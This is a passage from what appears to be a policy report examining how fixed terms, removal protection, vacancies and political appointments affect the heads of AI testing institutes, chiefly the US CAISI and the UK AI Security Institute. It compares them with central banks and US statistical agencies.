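Research on central banks also suggests that fixed terms only partly protect leaders. In a 1995 article, "Political Influence on the Central Bank", Alex Cukierman and Steven Webb measured how often governors were replaced soon after a political transition. Such replacements were much more common in developing countries than in industrial ones, even though many of the developing countries had laws giving governors fixed terms. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan later studied governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2005. Governors were more likely to be replaced as the end of their legal term approached, so terms had some effect, but elections, political instability and high inflation also raised the chance of replacement.

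High inflation complicates the argument for shielding agency heads from politicians. A government that replaces a central bank governor after prices have doubled may be interfering, or it may be holding the governor to account for failure. Both count as instability in tenure figures.

Fixed terms and removal protection cannot keep a leader in office if politicians abolish her agency. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), who studied how long British agencies survive, note that politicians keep this power and use it. Abolishing CAISI would not require a vote in Congress, because an executive decision created it.

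### Politics moves to the appointment

A government has more reason to choose a head carefully if it cannot easily dismiss her. The earlier model of loyalists and experts can show why. In it, a government's yearly loss is the square of the head's distance from its policy plus the variance of her errors. A loyalist's distance is zero, so one with a variance of 4 causes a loss of 4 a year.

Now suppose the government is considering an expert for a five-year term but does not know what she wants. She is equally likely to be at distance 0 or 3, and her errors have a variance of 1. The government's loss from appointing her will be either 1 or 10 a year, an average of 5.5. After a year, it will know her distance.

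If the government can dismiss the expert, it should appoint her. Its average loss in the first year is 5.5. In each of the other four years, it loses 1 if she is sympathetic and it keeps her, or 4 if it replaces her with the loyalist, for an average of 2.5. The expected total is 15.5, compared with 20 for five years of the loyalist. Even if dismissing her added 5 to the government's loss, the expected total would be only 18. If the government cannot dismiss her, its average loss over five years is 27.5, so it appoints the loyalist.

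In practice, governments seem more likely to appoint party allies to regulators that are more independent. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, examined about 700 appointments to senior posts at more than 100 regulators in sixteen Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. He counted people as linked to a governing party if, for example, they belonged to it, had stood for election for it or had worked for one of its politicians. Of the fifth of appointees at the least independent agencies, 14 per cent had such ties, compared with 35 per cent of the fifth at the most independent agencies.

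Ennser-Jedenastik found that governments were more likely to appoint someone from a governing party to a more independent agency, even after he allowed for the country, the agency's size and age, and the kind of post. The estimated chance rose from 3 per cent at the least independent agency to more than 25 per cent at the most independent. The odds were also almost three times as high for the chief executive as for other senior posts. In scilog's *Between party politics and independence*, he said that governments did not simply accept losing control, but "sought alternative ways of influencing matters instead".

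Another possible explanation is that countries where parties hand out many public jobs created more independent agencies because nobody trusted their ministers. Comparing agencies within the same country only partly addresses this problem. A secure job with a long term is also a better reward for a loyal party worker than one that may end next month. If that is the reason, governments were rewarding supporters and may not have cared much about policy. Many of the people he counted could also have been competent, since party membership is no evidence that someone cannot run a regulator.

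Party influence over appointments also varies greatly by country. Half of the Austrian appointees had ties to a governing party, while none of the Danish or Finnish ones did. Removal protection may therefore do more harm where parties already expect to fill such posts, and the United States is closer to Austria than to Denmark in this respect.

Across the two studies of party ties, formal independence is associated with more partisan appointments and then protects those appointees when their party loses power. A new government cannot easily replace its opponents' appointees, so it has a strong incentive to appoint its own partisans when posts become vacant.

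At the other extreme, the CAISI director was easy to replace in 2026, so the Commerce Department could risk appointing someone with Collin Burns's background without first satisfying everyone in the White House. A six-year protected term would probably have prevented his removal after four days, but it would also have made the department less likely to offer him the job.

### A four-year term at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

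A statistical agency is a closer comparison for an AI institute than a regulator or central bank, whose decisions bind other people. The agency measures things and publishes the results, which can embarrass a president, but it has no power to make anyone act on them.

The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the American jobs figures, serves for four years "unless sooner removed". Presidents used to let commissioners finish their terms. Keith Hall, whom George W. Bush appointed, served three of his four years under Barack Obama, and William Beach, Donald Trump's first commissioner, served his last two under Joe Biden. Neither had legal protection from dismissal. Presidents probably kept them because a fixed term created an expectation that they would stay, and because dismissing the head of a statistical agency looks bad.

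On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000 in total. Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours, claiming without evidence that someone had rigged the figures to make him look bad. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 in January 2024, so she had well over two years left in her term. Beach called the dismissal groundless. Commissioners do not calculate the monthly figures and see them only after the staff have finished.

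McEntarfer's case is unusually clear because the president publicly gave his reason on the day he fired her. It shows that a fixed term without removal protection depends on the president's restraint. Hardly anyone in Washington thinks the government should stop counting jobs, and McEntarfer had won a cross-party vote, but the president still fired her. This is evidence against the view that agreement on an agency's purpose protects its head.

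Choosing her successor was harder than dismissing her. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had criticised the bureau's figures, but the White House withdrew his name at the end of September. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau. In this case, Senate confirmation seems to have influenced who got the job more than the fixed term did.

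### Census directors who resigned

The director of the Census Bureau, which, like CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, has a five-year term and slightly more protection from removal. The president may remove the director but must send Congress the reasons at least 60 days beforehand.

The two most recent confirmed directors of the US Census Bureau both resigned before their terms ended, so the law requiring presidents to explain dismissals did not apply. Steven Dillingham, a Trump appointee, left on the day of Biden's inauguration in January 2021, after whistleblowers complained that he was rushing out figures on immigrants without legal status. Robert Santos, a Biden appointee, announced his resignation ten days after Trump returned to office, with almost two years of his term remaining. Such a law gives presidents a reason to prefer resignations to dismissals. A duty to report on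 every early departure would cover resignations too, though a director who wanted to leave quietly might still decline to say why.

After Santos left, his deputy, Ron Jarmin, became acting director. In September 2025 George Cook, from the office of the Commerce Department's under secretary for economic affairs, replaced him. Trump had announced in August that he wanted a new census excluding people in the country illegally. An acting director has no fixed term, so he is poorly placed to resist such an instruction or even to point out that it may be unlawful.

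The president may have been discouraged from making a quick nomination because Census directors' terms start on fixed dates and a replacement serves only the rest of the current one. Anyone confirmed in late 2025 would have had little more than a year in the job, unless the president reappointed him. The next full term begins on 1 January 2027 and covers the 2030 census, and a Senate with a Democratic majority takes over two days later. If Congress gave CAISI's director a fixed term, it could avoid this problem by starting a new term whenever someone took office.

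### Whether protection changes the work

The evidence that protection changes what agencies do is the weakest of all. Central banks have the longest record. Countries with more independent central banks have tended to have lower inflation, but Ennser-Jedenastik notes that the result depends on which countries and years a study includes. The link also appears stronger in rich countries than in poor ones. A country whose voters hate inflation may both pass a law protecting its central bank and keep prices stable, in which case the law explains only part of the low inflation.

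Economists can compare inflation across countries, but nobody has an equivalent measure for AI institutes. A count of published reports would leave out the tests that a director decided not to run.

Trump's dismissal of McEntarfer is a small test of what happens when a president removes an agency head over her results. The jobs figures did not improve. Five weeks later, the bureau reported that employers had added only 22,000 jobs in August, and it revised June's figure to a loss of 13,000, the first monthly fall since 2020.

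One report cannot show that the dismissal had no effect. A nervous official might change a survey's design in ways that take years to notice, and the acting commissioner, William Wiatrowski, was a career official whom Trump had not chosen for his views. But the case suggests that the bureau's independence did not depend mainly on its commissioner. Career staff calculate the figures by a published method, so anyone who wanted to change a result would have to involve many people. The release dates are announced long in advance, so anyone who held back a result would have to explain the delay.

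CAISI's methods are new, its staff choose tests to suit each model, and it has no public schedule for its reports. When officials told it to pause publication in June 2026, outsiders could not point to a missed date. A rule requiring the centre to publish something about each model within a set number of weeks of testing it would not need the Supreme Court's approval, and it would still apply after a president dismissed the director.

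## What political appointments and vacancies cost an agency

Erika McEntarfer's dismissal in 2025 did no obvious harm to the American jobs figures, probably because career staff calculate them by a long-established method. Agencies whose work depends more on the person in charge may fare worse. Political scientists have tried to measure how much worse, mostly in American agencies far bigger than an AI institute.

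### Programme grades under appointees and career managers

Between 2002 and 2008 George W. Bush's budget office graded about a thousand federal programmes using a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool, or PART. The office's examiners answered some 30 questions about each programme's purpose, planning, management and results, and turned the answers into a score out of 100.

Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) used the scores to compare programmes under political appointees with programmes under career civil servants, and found that the appointees' programmes got lower grades. According to Government Executive's *Agencies run by career execs get better management grades* (2005), an early version of the study covered 245 bureau heads. It traced most of the gap to the career managers' longer experience in the bureau they ran and longer stay in the job. The appointees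 had more education and more varied careers, but Nextgov's *Princeton study says federal careerists make better managers* (2005) reported that neither made them better managers.

Nick Gallo and Lewis later examined 1,016 programmes and separated appointees who had come from the president's campaign or party from the rest. Programmes run by campaign and party appointees scored lower than those run by other appointees or career executives, according to The Monkey Cage's *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013). A president who appoints outsiders for their skill may therefore harm programmes less than one who rewards supporters.

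These comparisons have weaknesses. A president may send appointees to programmes that are already in trouble, and that trouble would then explain the low grades. Some appointees may also want their programmes to fail, a possibility Lewis discusses in his *Web Appendix for “Testing Pendleton’s Premise”* (2011). An appointee sent to wind down a grant scheme could earn a terrible grade while doing what the president asked.

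The budget office staff who graded programmes under PART also worked for the president. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* cites earlier findings that liberal agencies and programmes scored lower. If Bush also put more appointees in those agencies, as presidents tend to do where they expect disagreement, some of the gap in scores may reflect the graders' politics. But the budget office also had a reason to grade the president's own appointees generously, which would make the true gap larger than the scores suggest.

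The finding about experience hardly applies to CAISI, because in April 2026 nobody could have worked there for much more than two years. A career scientist from elsewhere in NIST would have known the parent agency but not necessarily how to test a new AI model. A CSDI (2013) policy brief on Gallo and Lewis's work also reports that managers who had held their posts longer did better. That finding applies more easily to CAISI, where Chris Fall had about three months in the job.

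### Officials who disagree with the president

A civil servant usually keeps her job when the presidency changes parties, so the same person may work for a president she supports and then for one she doesn't. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) uses this to study officials who manage government contracts. An official's contracts ran further over budget and finished later when the president came from the party she opposed.

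The 2021 version by Spenkuch and colleagues estimated that politically opposed officials' cost overruns were 8 per cent higher than the average overrun. If contracts cost 10 per cent more than planned on average, these officials' contracts would cost 10.8 per cent more, which is an extra $8,000 on a $1 million contract.

Following the same official over time rules out the explanation that one party's supporters are worse at managing contracts. Other evidence would be needed to rule out that new superiors give harder contracts to officials they distrust. The economists think the main cause is morale, since their evidence suggests that officials who disagree with the president are less motivated.

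This result suggests that staff work a little better for a government they agree with, and supporters of political control could cite it. But replacing staff at every change of government would lose their experience, and the replacements would have the same problem after the next election. Keeping the existing staff seems to do little harm by comparison.

The size of the effect at an AI institute is hard to estimate. The study measured party, but a tester might become demoralised because her institute had dropped work she thought important, whichever party she voted for. The harm would also be harder to measure, because a demoralised tester may only fail to try a clever attack on a model, while a demoralised contract manager causes extra spending that an economist can find. Disagreement with politicians might occasionally help. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic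 Effort* proposes that an agency may work harder for sceptical politicians if they can monitor what it does. A distrusted institute might document its tests more carefully.

Some officials who disagree with a president leave. Kathleen Doherty, David Lewis and Scott Limbocker studied departures of senior career executives in the 2019 article "Executive Control and Turnover in the Senior Executive Service". Records of departures are a poor measure of what an agency loses, because a departure counts the same whether the manager was mediocre or irreplaceable. Many senior executives are also close to retirement and may find a change of president a convenient time to go. A large department can usually cover for one of them, but a small institute may have only one person who knows how to run a particular biological test.

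### Empty posts and acting heads

At any time, 30 per cent or more of the leadership jobs in cabinet departments have no Senate-confirmed appointee, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024). Piper and Lewis (2022) compared vacancies during Trump's first term with a 2020 survey in which federal executives rated their agencies' performance. Agencies with vacancies of three or four years were rated about one standard deviation lower than those with confirmed leaders throughout. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an agency from the middle to below about 84 per cent of the others.

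Piper and Lewis thought vacancies did harm mainly because temporary leaders have little reason to begin work that will produce results after they leave, staff lose morale, and outsiders invest less in working with the agency. An AI company, for instance, might delay building a secure system for sharing its models until it knew who would run the institute.

The executives in that survey were rating their own agencies, and some may have given low marks because they resented having no leader. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2026) therefore used ratings from executives who worked closely with an agency. Vacancies were still associated with lower ratings. But a president may leave posts empty at agencies he cares little about, and those agencies may also lose money and influence for the same reason. If so, filling the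 posts would repair only part of the damage.

Both studies cover posts that need Senate confirmation. The CAISI director's post doesn't, but the studies' explanations don't depend on a Senate vote. CAISI had a known director for about 91 of the 641 days between Elizabeth Kelly's departure and 8 November 2026. The roughly 550 days without one are less than the three or four years in Piper and Lewis's worst cases, but they make up most of the centre's short existence.

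An acting head is sometimes no worse than a vacancy, or even than a permanent head. The legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell concludes that acting officials generally hurt performance and accountability but sometimes bring expertise an agency needs. Arvind Raman knows engineering and, as head of NIST, can speak for CAISI's parent agency. But he also has to run all of NIST, and companies don't know how long he will lead the centre.

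### What a political appointee can bring

Haglund and Lewis (2013) note that scholars disagree about political appointees, and that some consider well-chosen ones essential to good performance. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has had both well-chosen and poorly chosen leaders. In 1993 Bill Clinton chose James Lee Witt, a political ally who had run emergency services in Arkansas while Clinton was governor. FEMA recovered from a terrible reputation under Witt, and Clinton later gave him cabinet rank. Michael Brown, who led FEMA during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, had spent years as an official of a horse association before joining the agency in 2001.

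In a 2006 article, George Krause, Lewis and James Douglas studied a more technical task, American states' forecasts of their own revenue, which have the advantage that they can later be checked against the actual figures. States forecast most accurately when they filled one level of the forecasting agency by political appointment and the other by merit hiring. CAISI had roughly this arrangement under Kelly, with a political appointee in charge and technical specialists below her.

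An appointee's access to the government matters most when the agency can only advise. Suppose a career director answers 90 per cent of technical questions correctly, but the White House acts on only 30 per cent of her answers because it doesn't trust her. An appointee is right 70 per cent of the time, and the White House acts on 80 per cent of his answers. Out of 100 questions, it acts on 27 correct answers and 3 wrong ones from her, and on 56 correct answers and 24 wrong ones from him. With him, the White House acts on 29 more correct answers and 21 more wrong ones, so he is the better choice only if the harm from acting on a wrong answer is less than about 1.4 times the benefit of acting on a correct one. A wrong answer about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen could easily do more harm than that.

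A government can also give someone other than the director access to its leaders. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer.

### What CAISI published as its leaders changed

CAISI's published work gives little sign of the turmoil above it.

| Published | Model | Head of the centre | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
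| 30 September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | No known director | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chris Fall | Capabilities |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Chris Fall | Capabilities, safeguards, security |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Arvind Raman (acting) | Cyber capabilities and safeguards |

The first assessment in the table, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out almost eight months after Kelly left. The centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the month Collin Burns joined and left. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models.

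CAISI staff finished the 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release. They found that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. CAISI posted a summary online on 17 July, three days before Fall resigned.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared three days after CAISI's director resigned and a week after the model's release. Changing directors evidently did not stop the centre's staff from testing a new model quickly. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models.

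The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but these dates show that this was not true in July. Any pause in June was therefore either short or had exceptions for Chinese models.

The subjects of the centre's assessments changed more than their pace. Under Kelly, the centre and the British institute tested an unreleased model from Anthropic and another from OpenAI, according to NIST's list of the centre's work. All four assessments in the table are of Chinese models. The 2025 DeepSeek report covered censorship, but the published findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't mention it, which fits Khanna's complaint about the latest evaluations. The Kimi K3 assessment was narrow partly because of how the model's maker hosted it. The administration's priorities probably explain the choice of Chinese models more than the empty post does.

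The published reports also cover only a small part of the centre's work, so outsiders cannot judge most of it. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026, some of them of unreleased models.

### Agreements, staff and money

NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, twelve days after the department chose Fall. They built on earlier partnerships, which officials had renegotiated to fit directives from Lutnick and the AI Action Plan. Most of the renegotiation probably took place before Fall arrived. Edwards reports that the agreements let the centre test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and that companies often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The centre also had no permanent director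 in March, when it made agreements with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on testing AI systems while keeping data confidential, and with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing.

These agreements are evidence that the department and the centre's staff could make deals without a director. But Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website about the three companies' agreements without explanation. Removing a web page does not cancel an agreement, but it might make a company less sure that the government supported the centre.

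The technical staff seem to have been more stable than the directors. Transformer reported that Paul Christiano, who joined in 2024, was still head of AI safety in July 2026, and that many people thought the centre had some of the best technical talent in Washington. In November the Associated Press mentioned departures, but not how many people had left or what their jobs were.

Staff also lost some written protection. In October Senator Ron Wyden (2026) complained to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that his department, which includes NIST, had removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy in August. Wyden did not say that anyone had interfered with an AI evaluation, but a scientist under political pressure would now find it harder to cite a rule against it.

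Some of CAISI's weakness comes from a shortage of money. The British institute has several times its budget and, according to Transformer, more than three times its staff. Transformer also noted that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some in private, and its classified findings would not appear in such documents. With so much more money, the British institute should also find more vulnerabilities, whoever runs CAISI. The British institute had also been under an interim director since September 2025.

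### CAISI's place in federal decisions

CAISI seems to have gained influence while it had no director and lost some after Fall arrived, which suggests that vacancies are not the main reason for its lack of influence. In July 2025, during the long gap after Kelly, the AI Action Plan gave the centre new work, including the evaluations of Chinese models. In June 2026, with Fall in charge, the administration gave important testing work to others.

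Trump's executive order of 2 June told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers (Budd 2026). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise in a letter to two White House officials but asked the administration to let CAISI keep doing its own work alongside the NSA.

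Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal report *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by Hindustan Times. The White House had also published a national security memo whose section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not CAISI. According to Transformer, CAISI was only marginally involved in the decision to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

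Fall's presence did not prevent any of this, though he had been in the job for less than six weeks when Trump signed the order. A director with two years in the job might have known whom to call and had a better chance of keeping the work. It is also possible that no director could have kept it, because the NSA and the Treasury had much stronger reasons to want a say once models could carry out serious cyberattacks.

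### Work that never began

A centre can keep publishing reports through a change of leaders because staff have already built the tests and know how to run them. The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, used a scoring method from the centre's earlier reports. A director matters more for work that nobody has started, such as persuading a company to share something new, asking the White House for money, or deciding to test a model whose developer has powerful allies.

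Suppose an institute could do ten projects in a year. Six repeat familiar tests on new models, and four need a director to settle a dispute with another agency. Without a director, staff finish the six and never begin the four. If the institute also published six reports the year before, its output looks steady. The other four projects don't appear in any list of publications, and staff who expect no decision may not even write a memo proposing them.

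NIST created its AI consortium alongside the institute in 2024 to get advice from companies, universities and other organisations, and it grew from about 200 members to about 280. When NIST relaunched the consortium in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. Without that record, it is hard to tell whether the consortium met often and produced useful advice or did almost nothing for two years.

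Internal records such as project plans, refused job offers and emails from companies asking whom to deal with could settle some of these questions. They would reveal more about the harm a vacancy does than a count of reports would. But the administration has been reluctant to release such documents. It declined to give a nonprofit key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

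Critics of the turnover can't assume that the hidden losses were large, because a centre with $10 million a year would have had to leave many good projects undone even under an excellent director. The clearest evidence would come if a permanent director arrived while the budget and mandate stayed the same. If the centre then began kinds of work it had not attempted for a year, the vacancy had probably been holding it back.

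## When the head of a national AI institute becomes politically contested

A post is politically contested when people openly dispute who should fill it or why someone left it. The dispute may be between rival parties, within a government, or between a government and a company. Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work as CAISI, also lacks a statutory basis, and relies on the same few companies for its models. Since 2023 it has gone through a change of ruling party, a new prime minister, a new name and the abolition of its department, without an open dispute over who should run it.

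### An investor as chair

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced that Ian Hogarth would chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Hogarth had co-founded the concert service Songkick and had reportedly invested in more than 40 start-ups, according to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?*. In April he had written in the *Financial Times* that companies were racing towards "God-like AI" and should slow down. His investments in AI companies and his strong public views about them could easily have made him a divisive choice.

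The government made Ian Hogarth give up his financial interests in AI companies within the taskforce's scope and published the terms. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he held shares in four such companies: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three at their value when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He kept his job at the investment firm Plural but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies the institute might test.

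Hogarth gave up some shares in Britain because of a tie to Anthropic, while Collin Burns reportedly lost his job in Washington over one. This comparison is slightly too favorable to Britain, because the British government had no quarrel with Anthropic in 2023, and Hogarth was a chair with an outside job, whereas Burns was to run CAISI. Still, anyone who doubted Hogarth's impartiality could look up what he had owned and what he had agreed to do about it.

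Officials ran the institute from day to day. The first director, Oliver Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office.

| Post | Holder | Period | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | From June 2023, reappointed until 9 December 2025 | Technology investor |
| Director | Oliver Ilott | 2023 to August 2025 | Civil servant |
| Interim director | Adam Beaumont | September 2025 to August 2026 | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
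| Director | Henry de Zoete | From August 2026 | Government adviser and company founder |

### What Labour kept

After Labour won the general election of July 2024, it gave Hogarth another year, although he would have been easy to replace. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology classed him as a "ministerial direct appointee", meaning that the Secretary of State had chosen him personally. His term ended on 11 December 2024, and Labour could have let it lapse without giving a reason. Non-renewal is the most common way for heads of European regulators to leave for political reasons.

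This suggests that Labour was content with what the institute was doing. It is better evidence than Ilott also staying, because British civil servants normally stay when the government changes. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, so if anything the party wanted to go further than Sunak. Sunak has not turned against the institute he created either. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework", he said in an interview in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, published by The Indian Express.

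On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Labour's Science Secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. His department added that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American renaming four months later was similar in substance, but Howard Lutnick used it to attack the previous administration's AI policy, while Kyle presented his as a clearer label for existing work. Hogarth and Ilott both stayed in their posts after the British change.

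### From an intelligence official to a Conservative adviser

Ilott left the director's post in August 2025 because he was promoted to interim director general for AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists the institute among his responsibilities. Adam Beaumont of GCHQ took over as the institute's interim director in September. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that the institute confirmed the appointment only after a journalist asked.

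Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw Beaumont's arrival as a further step towards defence and away from safety. That may be right, in which case ministers changed the kind of person in charge by waiting for a vacancy, which causes far less trouble than dismissing someone. But Beaumont's successor, Henry de Zoete, doesn't fit the pattern, because he is not an intelligence official and his links are with the other party.

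De Zoete was a special adviser to the Conservative minister Michael Gove from 2010 to 2013 and later digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). He advised Sunak on AI until July 2024 and led the effort to set up the institute (Oxford Martin School, *Henry de Zoete*). In March 2026 the Labour government gave him a part-time civil service job as an adviser on AI and investment, and by 21 August it had made him the institute's director (UKTN, 2026, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*). The nearest American equivalent would be Donald Trump asking Elizabeth Kelly to return to run CAISI.

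The date of his appointment is poor evidence of political interference. He was appointed about a month after Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July, but Beaumont had only been filling in and returned to GCHQ. The government had advertised the post publicly, at a salary of £100,000 to £162,500 (Jobsgopublic's *Director AISI*). Recruitment at that level usually takes months, so it probably began under Starmer.

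Jade Leung's departure in September could be misread in the same way. She was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and she gave up both jobs within ten weeks of Burnham's arrival. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to "personal circumstances". That official explanation proves little by itself, but a government that wanted her out would be unlikely to make her vice-chair of the institute and an adviser to its new AI Taskforce on the same day.

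### The promised statute

The Labour government set out its legislative programme in the King's Speech of July 2024 and promised to seek requirements for developers of the most powerful models. That November Kyle told a *Financial Times* conference that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Such a body usually has its own board and chief executive, so the director would have gained some formal independence from ministers.

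By December 2026 the government had not produced the bill. Kyle first put it off in favour of a broader one. Kanishka Narayan, who became AI minister, said at Labour's 2026 conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit but probably not a prosecution (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

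Two weeks later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The autumn budget then gave the institute an extra £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 1 December, in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, Khan (2026) was still complaining that the government would not commit to new laws.

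The lack of a statute left the institute easy to move, though it has not obviously made the director's job less safe. On 21 July, the day after Burnham took office, his government announced that it would scrap the science department and put AI policy and dealings with the institute under the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026)). Britain publicly announced the move of its whole institute, whereas the American plan to move three CAISI officials to the White House came out in a press report.

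The lack of a statute hurt the institute more in its dealings with companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot compel anyone to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. The White House had influence over the companies but no power over the director's post, and nobody in this serious political dispute over AI testing is known to have asked for a different director.

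In late November the institute's findings became important to the prime minister. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) set out the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they thought, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham quoted this conclusion to a committee of MPs, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he asked the institute to publish the letter. The warning was useful to him because he wanted an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20, so it tested the directors' security in their jobs much less than a letter concluding that his plans were pointless would have.

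### South Korea's change of president

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded research body. Its first director was Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. Six days after the opening, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly impeached him within two weeks, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. Lee Jae-myung, from the main opposition party, won the presidential election on 3 June. Kim was still running the institute at the end of 2025.

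The fact that Kim stayed in his job means more in South Korea than it would in Britain, because new South Korean governments have often pushed out their predecessors' appointees at public bodies. In 2022 the Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence for a former environment minister who had pressed such appointees to resign. The conviction may have made later ministers more careful. If so, both the criminal law and agreement about his work helped Kim keep his job.

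South Korea's National Assembly passed an AI Basic Act almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, during the constitutional crisis over Yoon. The act took effect in January 2026 and lets the science minister operate a safety institute. Britain put off its own bill, though it faced no comparable crisis.

But Lee also had little reason to care who held the post. His main aim in AI was to build up South Korean industry, and he recruited senior people from the technology companies Naver and LG. Kim had presented the institute as a partner for companies, not a regulator, which suited that policy. He also worked for a research body, so a minister who disliked him would have had to go through ETRI to remove him. South Korea therefore shows that a head can outlast a bitter change of government when the office is small and useful to both sides, but it is a poor guide to cases where the head's findings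 damage someone powerful.

### Institutes inside other institutions

Japan, Singapore and Canada also put some or all of the work inside existing bodies. Japan's institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which the economy ministry oversees, and its first executive director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan. Singapore gave the role to a centre at Nanyang Technological University led by the computer scientist Lam Kwok Yan. Canada's government runs its institute from the industry department, but CIFAR, a research charity, manages much of the research and chose two academics to direct it.

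Japan, Canada and Singapore have each kept the same ruling party since their institutes opened. The Liberal Democrats have led every Japanese government in that time, though the prime minister has changed more than once. In Canada, Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025, but both are Liberals. The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since before independence.

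The European Union's AI Office differs from all of them because it helps to enforce a law. The European Commission created it by a decision in January 2024, and the AI Act then gave it duties over general-purpose models. The act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lucilla Sioli, the office's first head, is a career official who had already run the Commission's work on AI policy. She stayed when a new Commission took office in December 2024, but this was little like a change of government because Ursula von der Leyen was president of both Commissions.

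| Institute | Legal basis | Who chooses the head | Heads | What followed a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Executive decision, 2023 | Minister for the first chair; open competition for the current director | Hogarth (chair); Ilott, Beaumont, de Zoete (directors) | Chair and director stayed in 2024 |
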